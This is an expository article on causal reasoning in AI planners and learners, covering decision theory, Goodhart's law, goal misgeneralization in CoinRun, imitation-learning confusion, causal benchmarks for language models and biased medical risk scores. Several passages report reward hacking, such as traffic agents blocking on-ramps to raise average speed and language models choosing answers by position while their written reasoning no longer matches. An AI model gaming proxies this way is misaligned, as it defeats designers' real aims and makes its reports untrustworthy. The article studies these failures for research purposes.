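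In a software planner, the database fields are a fairly exact counterpart to the tickle. If the planner's choice depends only on those fields, and its predictions take all of them into account, then its decision to remove trailers gives no further evidence about the weather. The frequencies in the county records are the wrong ones for that decision, because they come from places where land prices, zoning and family budgets set the number of trailers. An evidential reasoner who kept track of who had moved the trailers would leave them alone too. The planner's error comes from treating an old frequency as if it described the planner's own act, so it doesn't refute evidential decision theory.

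The two theories still give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that it contains the million, but taking both gains an extra thousand dollars whatever the predictor has done. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal (2026) argues for taking both boxes in any version that people could stage today, where the predictor would rely on statistical patterns. Neal also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and that even causal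 decision theory would then favor taking one box. Tornado planning has no such predictor, since storms don't form in response to forecasts of what the planner will do.

### Asking a model for a good outcome

Some systems work without a list of actions. Their designers train a sequence model, the type of program behind chatbots, on records of situations, actions and results. When they give the model a desired result, it produces the action that usually accompanied such results in the records. The Decision Transformer, for example, takes a target total reward as part of its input.

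Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a puzzle to show what can go wrong when a model of this type acts. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows which box is which always opens the one with the prize. The model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, which omit the arrangement. It predicts the expert's results without error, because whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

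When the model then has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. But it processes its own pick just as it processed the expert's, as proof of where the prize is, so it predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They also describe a hypothetical fast-food chatbot that generates the claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, uses that claim as evidence about the menu, and repeats it after the customer has corrected it.

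The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and everything else as observations. P(prize | box 1) is 1, but back-door adjustment over the two arrangements gives one half for P(prize | do(box 1)). Ortega and colleagues stress that this calculation requires the causal structure. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the confident prediction would be right. The problem disappears if the model observes the arrangement before it chooses, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer.

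Asking for a good outcome brings the delusion back, because the person asking cannot change the hidden facts that used to produce it. In the invented counties, 55% of those without a strike in a given year have few trailers. Among those with no strike in ten years, the share is 77%, assuming that years are independent. A model that set trailer numbers by sampling from such counties would remove more trailers as the request became more ambitious, without changing the storms.

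Luck causes a related failure even without a confounder. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 one time in ten and loses 1 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.4. Every record with a payoff of 5 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 5 will gamble every time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) presents a similar gambling task in which methods such as the Decision Transformer fail even with infinite data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high reward favors actions with a good best case over actions with a good average. Such methods find the best policy only if outcomes involve almost no chance, or if the target reward matches what the best policy would earn.

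A new architecture would probably not help. According to the survey, a small, simple network that receives the same kind of target does as well as the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks. Both the good and the bad results seem to come mostly from the request for a reward.

### Learning from other people's decisions

Ortega and colleagues distinguish the delusions they describe from confounding in the data. A model can treat its own actions correctly and still learn the wrong effects if it is trained on a log of decisions by people who knew something that isn't in the log.

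In another invented case, an emergency manager decides each day whether to open a storm shelter. On one day in ten, a forecaster phones to warn of high danger. The manager opens the shelter on 90% of those days and on 10% of the others. Someone dies on 20% of high-danger days if the shelter is closed and on 10% if it is open. On other days, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. Opening the shelter halves the risk of a death at either level of danger.

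The log records whether the shelter was open and whether anyone died, but not the phone call. Someone died on 5.3% of the days the shelter was open and 1.2% of the days it was closed. A planner that treats this difference as the shelter's effect will keep the shelter closed, which raises the share of fatal days from 2.0% under the manager to 2.9%. Opening it every day would have lowered the share to 1.45%. Unlike in the county example, where the confounder made a useless action look helpful, here it makes a helpful action look deadly. The shelter looks even worse when the manager is better at judging danger.

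Copying the manager's habits is safer than estimating effects from the log, but it still does not match the manager's results. The manager opened the shelter on 18% of days. A program that opens it equally often, but without the phone call, opens it mostly on the wrong days, and 2.6% of days are fatal.

Recording the call solves the problem, because the adjustment formula then gives the correct figures of 1.45% for an open shelter and 2.9% for a closed one. Often, though, nobody can reconstruct what a doctor, dispatcher or caseworker noticed at the time. The missing evidence then has to come from new decisions in which no hidden factor influences the action, as in a randomized pilot.

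### Goodhart's law

A similar warning in economics goes back to 1975, when Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. People now use Goodhart's law to mean that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone makes it the target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind this into four types.

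- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest values also picks the most flattering noise. A planner with a long list of actions tends to choose one whose prediction errs in its favor.
- **Extremal.** The relationship held in the range that people had observed, and optimization pushes the system outside it.
- **Causal.** The intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal.
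- **Adversarial.** Other people respond to the measure for reasons of their own. If a government paid for every trailer that left a county, some owners would have a reason to bring trailers in.

The causal type has three forms. In metric manipulation, the planner sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, like a teacher who improves the class's grades by altering them. Hauling away empty trailers is another example. In the second form, the planner acts on something that lies between the goal and the measure, so the measure changes but the goal may not. In the third, the planner acts on a shared cause of the goal and the measure. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills may raise the scores on two tests, but each score will then be a weaker predictor of the other, because those skills were part of what linked the scores and no longer vary as they did before.

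Manheim and Garrabrant do not count every mistake about a shared cause as causal. A planner that only selects among existing cases, without changing them, can use the measure even if its causal diagram is wrong. Suppose an agency stores emergency supplies in counties with many trailers because it believes that trailers attract tornadoes. The belief is false, but the supplies still go where strikes are two and a half times as common. The measure stops being useful if the agency first narrows the choice to stormy counties, because among those counties the number of trailers is unrelated to strikes.

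The same problem appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy. If the program does well on the proxy and badly on the real aim, this is called reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of correlation. The definition uses a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

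One test simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars influence many human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars optimized for average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps stood still indefinitely. The score for the true aim fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

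By this definition, hauling trailers out of the invented counties would not be reward hacking if the true reward counts only deaths, since the number of deaths doesn't change, but it would be if the true reward also counts the money spent. The definition covers only actions that do harm compared with ordinary practice, so it can miss an action that has no effect.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what a new policy gains:

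gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation under that policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's, so the penalty grows as the new policy moves away from the conditions in which the correlation held. The bound holds only for policies limited to combinations of situation and action that the base policy sometimes produces.

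Training with a penalty of this kind produced a traffic score of −1,150, better than the base policy and not far from the −930 from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation the improvement was smaller, from −12.26 to −10.68 with the most successful χ² penalty, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. Both results use the tested penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers often cannot measure outside a simulation.

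In the invented counties, the bound can give a false guarantee if the confounder is missing from the data. The proxy is "few trailers" and the true reward is a low chance of a strike, and the two correlate at 0.6. Hauling trailers out of every trailer county raises the proxy by one standard deviation, but the penalty is about 1.17, so the formula doesn't guarantee a gain. If the planner hauls from only a fraction of the counties, chosen regardless of weather, both numbers shrink in proportion and there is still no guarantee. But if storminess is left out of the data and the penalty is calculated from trailer numbers alone, the penalty drops to 0.8, and the formula appears to guarantee that the chance of a strike will fall by at least four percentage points. That guarantee doesn't hold, because the theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the situations and actions in the model,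 and a hidden confounder breaks that assumption.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

A planner with the right causal model would avoid these errors, except those caused by noise in its estimates. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse result: any agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The paper measures performance by regret, the utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The agent's choices determine the causal model exactly when regret is zero and approximately when regret is small, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

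The theorem has demanding conditions.

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, and treating one does not.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent does well under every "local intervention" and every random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes a variable, shifts it or otherwise transforms it without reference to the other variables, and hiding one of the agent's inputs also counts.
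- The agent receives a description of each change, and whoever analyzes its choices knows its utility.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely tuned ones a causal relation doesn't affect expected utility and so can't be inferred from the choices.

The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. The invented counties can illustrate a simplified version. An agent decides whether to station a rescue team in a county, which is worthwhile if the chance of a strike is above 50%. An analyst offers a lottery in which someone fills the county with trailers with probability q, and otherwise a strike is certain. If p is the agent's estimate of P(strike | do(many trailers)), the chance of a strike is q × p + (1 − q). An agent that correctly puts p at 17.5% stops sending the team once q passes 61%, while an agent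 that confuses seeing many trailers with putting them there, and so puts p at 25%, stops once q passes 67%. The analyst can therefore work out p from the switching point and, with enough lotteries over enough variables, reconstruct the whole diagram. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the same method with an agent that chooses between two treatments.

The example also shows why a slightly wrong model can go unnoticed. The confused agent makes a bad choice only if q lies between 61% and 67%, and even then it loses little.

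Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. To keep judging risk well without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A program that replaces the doctor needs the same knowledge. The theorem does not explain how to acquire it. If the training data cannot determine the direction of causation, the agent cannot learn it from any amount of reward and will fail under some change in conditions.

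One objection is that the assumption nearly contains the conclusion, since an agent that does well under every intervention must already know, in some sense, what interventions do. Richens and Everitt reply that the result is stronger than it looks, because the agent's choices in a single task, with a single utility, determine the causal relations among all the variables that influence that utility, including variables the agent never sees. The proof shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its choices carry the same information as one. A lookup table with the right decision for every change would satisfy the theorem without containing an explicit causal diagram.

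The condition on decisions matters more for planners that act on places. Hauling, anchoring and relocating are meant to change the environment, so the original theorem does not cover them. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did this in 2025 for sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment. The 2026 paper itself drops another assumption, that the agent is given a description of each change. Its agent observes only its own history, so any information it has about the current environment must be in its memory.

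*General agents contain world models* (2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, each taking several steps, must have learned approximately how its actions change the state of the world. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result need not have learned this, even if its results are perfect. Many systems that score addresses one at a time optimize only the immediate result, so scoring well is not evidence that they could predict the effect of an intervention.

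Designers can also give a planner a causal model from the start. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does this for planners that cannot observe the full state of their environment. It represents changes in the environment as interventions on a causal model, and the planner continually estimates both the current state and which changes have occurred. In the county example, such a planner would estimate the chance that a county is stormy before predicting what happens when the trailers leave. Its prediction could still be wrong if its initial model treated trailers as a cause of storms.

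## What trained agents and language models learn about causes

The planner in the county example makes its error at a visible step, when it edits a row and reads off an old frequency. A program trained by reward or by imitation has no such step to inspect. To find out what it has learned, researchers train it in settings where two things always occur together, then observe what it does when they are separated.

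### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a simple video game called CoinRun to test how well agents play levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was always against the wall at the far right, so an agent that went for the coin looked the same as one that just ran right. After training the agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, the researchers tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent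 keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw score needs a baseline for comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible and found that their agent's average reward hardly changed. But Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agents missed the coin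 less often than a policy that ignored it completely, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

The failures became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues tried different ranges of coin positions in training and found that spreading the coin evenly over the last 20% of a level was enough for agents to collect it anywhere. A little variety was not enough in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner. The agents went to that corner even after the cheese had moved. When the researchers spread the cheese over a growing region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

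"Run to the end" is only a guess at what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of a level, even when no coin was visible there, and peaked when the agent touched the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the actor reached the wall, it ran straight through, away from the spot the critic rated highest. This suggests that the actor had learned an even simpler rule, to keep moving right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization, but describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.

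### Why the reward cannot tell two goals apart

In the training levels, every attempt would get the same score whether the rule awarded 10 points for the coin or for reaching the end. A learning algorithm that receives only the screen and the score would therefore make the same adjustments and produce the same agent under either rule, however long it trained on those levels.

Training can fail to distinguish two goals even if their scores differ. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies in every version of the environment that occurs in training. The goal the agent learns then depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on its inductive biases, the patterns that the network and the training method pick up most readily. Langosco and colleagues expect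 an agent to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In another maze, they trained agents to reach a yellow line and then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, although the reward had not favored color over shape.

The end of a CoinRun level contains the coin that causes the reward, just as a kitchen contains the stove. In the senator's theory of STORMY, trailers contain people in the same way, so protecting trailers and protecting people earn the same score until some of the trailers are empty.

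An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if its training includes some evidence against it. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, apples earn a reward, monsters take away points and shields only protect against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, learned to collect shields. In episodes of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples, even though they had eaten apples in training and never earned anything for a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

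Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove how this can happen. Their argument can be illustrated with scores that run from 0 to 1 and an agent that always pursues the proxy. If doing so can reduce its true reward in only a share α of the training levels, the agent loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds the best policy and usually stops within some margin ε of it. If α ≤ ε, the agent that pursues the proxy falls within that margin. For example, if the coin is moved in 2% of levels, training that stops within 3% of the best score could produce an agent that ignores the coin.

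The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, but ordinary training did produce it in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze games. In two of the three games, agents pursued the proxy unless it failed in at least about 10% of training levels. In the third, about 1% was enough to stop them.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's score falls short of the best possible score. A second program searches for the levels with the highest regret and makes the agent practice them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret only where the cheese has moved, so it practices those levels more often. In theory, an agent trained to within ε of the optimum on this measure stays within ε of the best score whatever mix of levels it later meets. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere,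 while ordinary training failed at that share.

The method still needs levels in which the goals lead to different behavior. When the cheese was in the same place in all the original training levels, regret-based training succeeded only if the second program could edit levels to move the cheese. The method also has to estimate the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, its most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it estimated that score from the agent's past results. The method also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, which designers may have thought about least.

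Armstrong and colleagues had a person supply the missing information. Their algorithm explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward, and produced two candidate goals that corresponded to getting the coin and going right. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without a person choosing between them, reached 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, and two of the five authors work for the company Aligned AI.

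Most of these experiments study one training run at a time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether how an agent was trained predicts which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. It covers more than 100 training pipelines, many with several stages, and tests the agents from each in more than 250 such environments.

### Following the wrong partner

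Researchers designed the CoinRun test to expose a failure. Shah and colleagues found another failure in an agent that a different team had trained to learn from others. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route if the partner disappeared.

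Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a program that moved at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing would have earned about zero, so in this test competently pursuing the wrong goal did more damage than getting stuck.

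Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, an early large language model. They showed it ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned to ask a question first. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce the failure, so the cases do not show how common it is.

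### When more information makes a copy worse

In imitation learning, a program learns to predict an expert's next action from records of what the expert saw and did. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two programs that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is given images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other is given the same images with the dashboard covered. The first program can predict braking well from the light, so it learns to brake only when the light is on. But when the program is driving, the light comes on only after it has braked. The second program has to learn from the road, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

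A moment earlier, a pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked. This is the confounder, because it switched on the light and is also why the driver is still braking. P(braking | light on) is therefore high in the recordings, but P(braking | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching on the light by hand would not make the driver brake.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in standard control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Programs with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as programs without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in held-back recordings better but played worse, so the usual test, which measures that prediction, ranked the worse player higher.

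They found the same pattern in results from Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A program that also received the car's past path predicted the expert's driving better than a program that didn't. But when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, an average of 6.5 compared with 3.4. The results varied widely.

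De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network that can use or ignore any combination of inputs, then intervene to find out which combination is right. They either let different versions act and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the versions disagree most. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that this worked in simplified environments to which the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves. Its own method deals only with programs that repeat the expert's previous action, but needs no access to the environment during training.

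### Wolves, tanks and hospitals

Image classifiers can make the same kind of mistake with backgrounds. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the best-known example probably never happened. In that story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, and it learned to recognize the weather instead. The paper traces versions of the story back to 1992. In some the network detects clouds, and in others the time of day or how the film was developed. Nobody has found an original source, but the story likely began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues still use the story as an example.

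In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. All the wolf pictures they trained it on had snow in them. They wanted to see whether people would notice the problem when shown what the classifier relied on, and almost all of them did.

Some real medical classifiers learned similar shortcuts by accident. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another classifier, for chest X-rays, was more likely to predict pneumonia if the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. The hospital helps predict a patient's risk, but taking the X-ray somewhere else would not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

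### Recall or inference in language models

Language models can learn to choose an answer by its location. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded for correct answers to multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models learned to choose that position, even on kinds of questions they had not trained on, and the reasoning they wrote no longer matched the option they chose. Further training with unbiased questions reversed the effect, but unevenly.

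It is harder to test whether a language model can tell correlation from causation, because its training text contains so much about causes and effects. If a model answers that smoking causes cancer, the answer may come from the figures in the question or from that text. Researchers have argued about this at least since 2023, when a paper raised the question of whether language models are "causal parrots".

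Early tests supported the skeptics. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes Corr2Cause, a question set that gave models correlations between variables and asked what causal conclusions followed. Seventeen models of the time did little better than chance. Models trained for the task scored well, but not after the variables were renamed or the questions reworded. Scores also fell in a 2024 test that used recent news not in the models' training data. Today's models are much stronger, so the old scores are a poor guide to their abilities, but researchers still use both methods.

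*Caliper* (2026) explains why an ordinary question set cannot settle the dispute. Each question contains both a causal structure and familiar words, so a model that relies on the words can score as well as one that reasons about the structure. The question set therefore has the same problem as CoinRun. *Caliper* changes the words but keeps the structure, since a model that reasons about the structure should give the same answers. It tests fourteen models this way on three established question sets.

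*CausalFlip* (2026) uses questions in which the familiar association points to the wrong answer. The questions involve confounders, chains of causes, or colliders, which are common effects of two variables. *RAudit* (2026) tests whether a model will endorse a faulty causal claim, such as one that overlooks a confounder, when someone pushes it to agree.

A model may score lower on reworded questions because unfamiliar words make them harder to follow, so a lower score does not prove that its earlier answers came from memory. Recall is also not always a weakness. A model that recalls from the Storm Prediction Center's page that mobile home parks do not attract tornadoes would reject STORMY's plan without any inference, but it would need inference if nobody had yet written down the answer.

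*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 744 published social science studies of real policies to test how models reason about an intervention and the assumptions needed to measure its effect. The models do not receive a causal diagram. Published studies may be in their training data, though, so the models could be recalling answers instead of working them out.

### Finding a cause by experiment

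*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests models, including current ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems where recall is of little use. In its main part, ACED-REPAIR, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data center is doing badly, and the model has to find out why and recommend a fix. The system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The model can record data from 400 units as they normally run, or set controls to values it chooses and record 400 new units. These two options correspond to Pearl's seeing and doing. The model is allowed 15 experiments.

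The names and background stories are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random, so a control that matters in real greenhouses may do nothing here. Familiar names therefore don't reliably identify causes, just as the end of the level no longer reliably marked the coin's position after the coin was moved.

They score a fix by running it on the hidden causal model:

score = (result with the fix − result with no action) / (result with the best fix − result with no action)

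A fix passes if it scores 0.9 or more. An answer must also explain the problem well enough to be accepted, by naming the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates and the direction in which each effective control works.

On a set of 54 systems, 43% of GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models were below 4%. More of the fixes worked than would be expected from the explanations. Astra, for example, repaired 53% of the systems. The table gives the repair rate for each kind of system.

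| What makes the system difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounded variable looks like a cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| The records leave out some cases selectively | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| The correlation suggests the wrong direction | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| A control improves the reported result but not the real one | 78 | 72 | 72 |
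| Only a middle dose works | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Two separate causes each do part of the damage | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| A treatment helps one group and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-6 figures come from three runs on six systems of each kind, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts. The Opus figures come from one run on 60 systems of each kind.

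The confounded and reversed systems most resemble the mistake in the county example. The best models repaired many of them, but even Astra failed on about four in ten. All three did far worse when a system had two independent causes, which suggests that combining fixes is harder for them than dealing with confounding.

Chen and colleagues also traced how far each investigation got. In its first run, each GPT-6 model tested an effective control on its own in more than 90% of the systems, usually in the helpful direction, but tried a working fix in only about half. In the rest, it most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 tested an effective control on its own in 59% of systems and found the helpful direction in 44%. Across all the models, agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct explanation.

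A simple script did almost as well as the best model, repairing 51% of the systems. It took one set of measurements, ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them by experiment. Its success shows that correlation can be a good way to choose what to test. The script had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory, while the models saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to look up earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, but Sol's did not change. Small differences between models mean little here, because Sol's acceptance rate ranged from 22% to 43% over three runs on the same systems.

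In the other part, ACED-QUERY, the model receives a specific causal question and has four turns to gather data and answer. In some tasks it must find all the causes of a variable, and in others it must find a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. Opus 5.5 got 94% of the main tasks right in its best setup, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%, although Gemini almost never repaired a system in ACED-REPAIR. Astra, the best at repairs, reached only 77%. How well a model answers a causal question it is given is therefore a poor guide to whether it can work out which questions to ask. On a larger set of similar tasks, models that guessed without data scored between 38% and 58%, so wording and luck can produce a fairly high score on such questions.

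Chen and colleagues caution that their results cannot show whether a given failure comes from poor causal reasoning, poor statistics or a poor search. The systems are also artificial, and because roles are assigned at random, a model cannot use knowledge that a real investigator would. A model that starts with the controls most likely to matter in a real greenhouse gains no advantage, so its score may understate how well it would do on a familiar system. Chen and colleagues propose a future version in which such knowledge narrows the search without giving away the answer.

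## Ranking people by predicted risk instead of by what help would change

Hospitals, colleges and courts often can't afford to help everyone who needs it. Many use software that predicts from past records how badly each person will do, and they help the people with the worst predictions first. A program that ranks places by past harm works the same way. The list shows where harm is likely, and its users assume that their help will also prevent the most harm there.

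### What a risk score can mean

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates several quantities that a risk score might estimate. X is what the records show about a person, and Y is the outcome, such as whether the person dies. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have without help, and Y(1) is the outcome with help. Only one of the two happens, so nobody can observe the difference for a single person. E is again an average, here over people with the same X.

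- **E[Y | X]** is the average outcome in the records, whatever help those people received. Most deployed systems predict this.
- **E[Y(0) | X]** is the baseline risk, the average outcome if none of these people received help.
- **E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]** is the benefit, or conditional average treatment effect. It is how much the help changes the average outcome.

In Pearl's notation, the baseline risk for people with the same characteristics X is their average outcome Y under do(no help). The benefit is their average outcome under do(help) minus that baseline. If Y is a harm, help that works makes the benefit negative, and the people it protects most have the most negative values. With a fixed number of places, choosing those people prevents the most harm.

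A system can rank people wrongly because it predicts the wrong outcome, because its records show people who already had help, or because the people at highest risk are not the ones the help would change most.

### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra doctor's appointments. These programs are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

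Companies usually keep these algorithms secret, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the scores and inputs of one of the most widely used, along with patients' later health records. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment in the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

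The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients have less access to care, and as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, treatment that people cannot get adds nothing to the cost of their care. The American health system therefore spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

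Across the whole sample, Black patients had on average 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They also made nearly twice as many emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, which fits with poorer access to routine care. An algorithm trained to predict cost instead of illness learns from the gap in spending, which understates the gap in illness.

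Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a swap to estimate how much this changed who was selected. They compared White patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it, and replaced a White patient whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the swap raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

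The swap uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas an algorithm retrained to predict illness would have to forecast those conditions from the previous year's insurance claims. Its errors would probably keep the share of Black patients below 46.5%, so the simulation is more useful for measuring the problem than for predicting what retraining would achieve.

Predicting cost was a natural choice for the developers. Liu and colleagues note that much health data exists because hospitals have to bill insurers, so costs are readily available. A county that ranked streets by insured tornado losses would have equally convenient data and a similar problem, because a destroyed mobile home can cost insurers less than a damaged brick house.

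Even with a better label, the algorithm would predict patients' needs rather than how much they would benefit from being enrolled. The health systems want to enroll the patients who will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues describe finding these patients as a problem of causal inference, but the health systems treat it as a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

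### The asthma patients who seemed safe

In the mid-1990s, American researchers tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's chance of dying, and hospitals would admit patients at high risk and treat those at low risk as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

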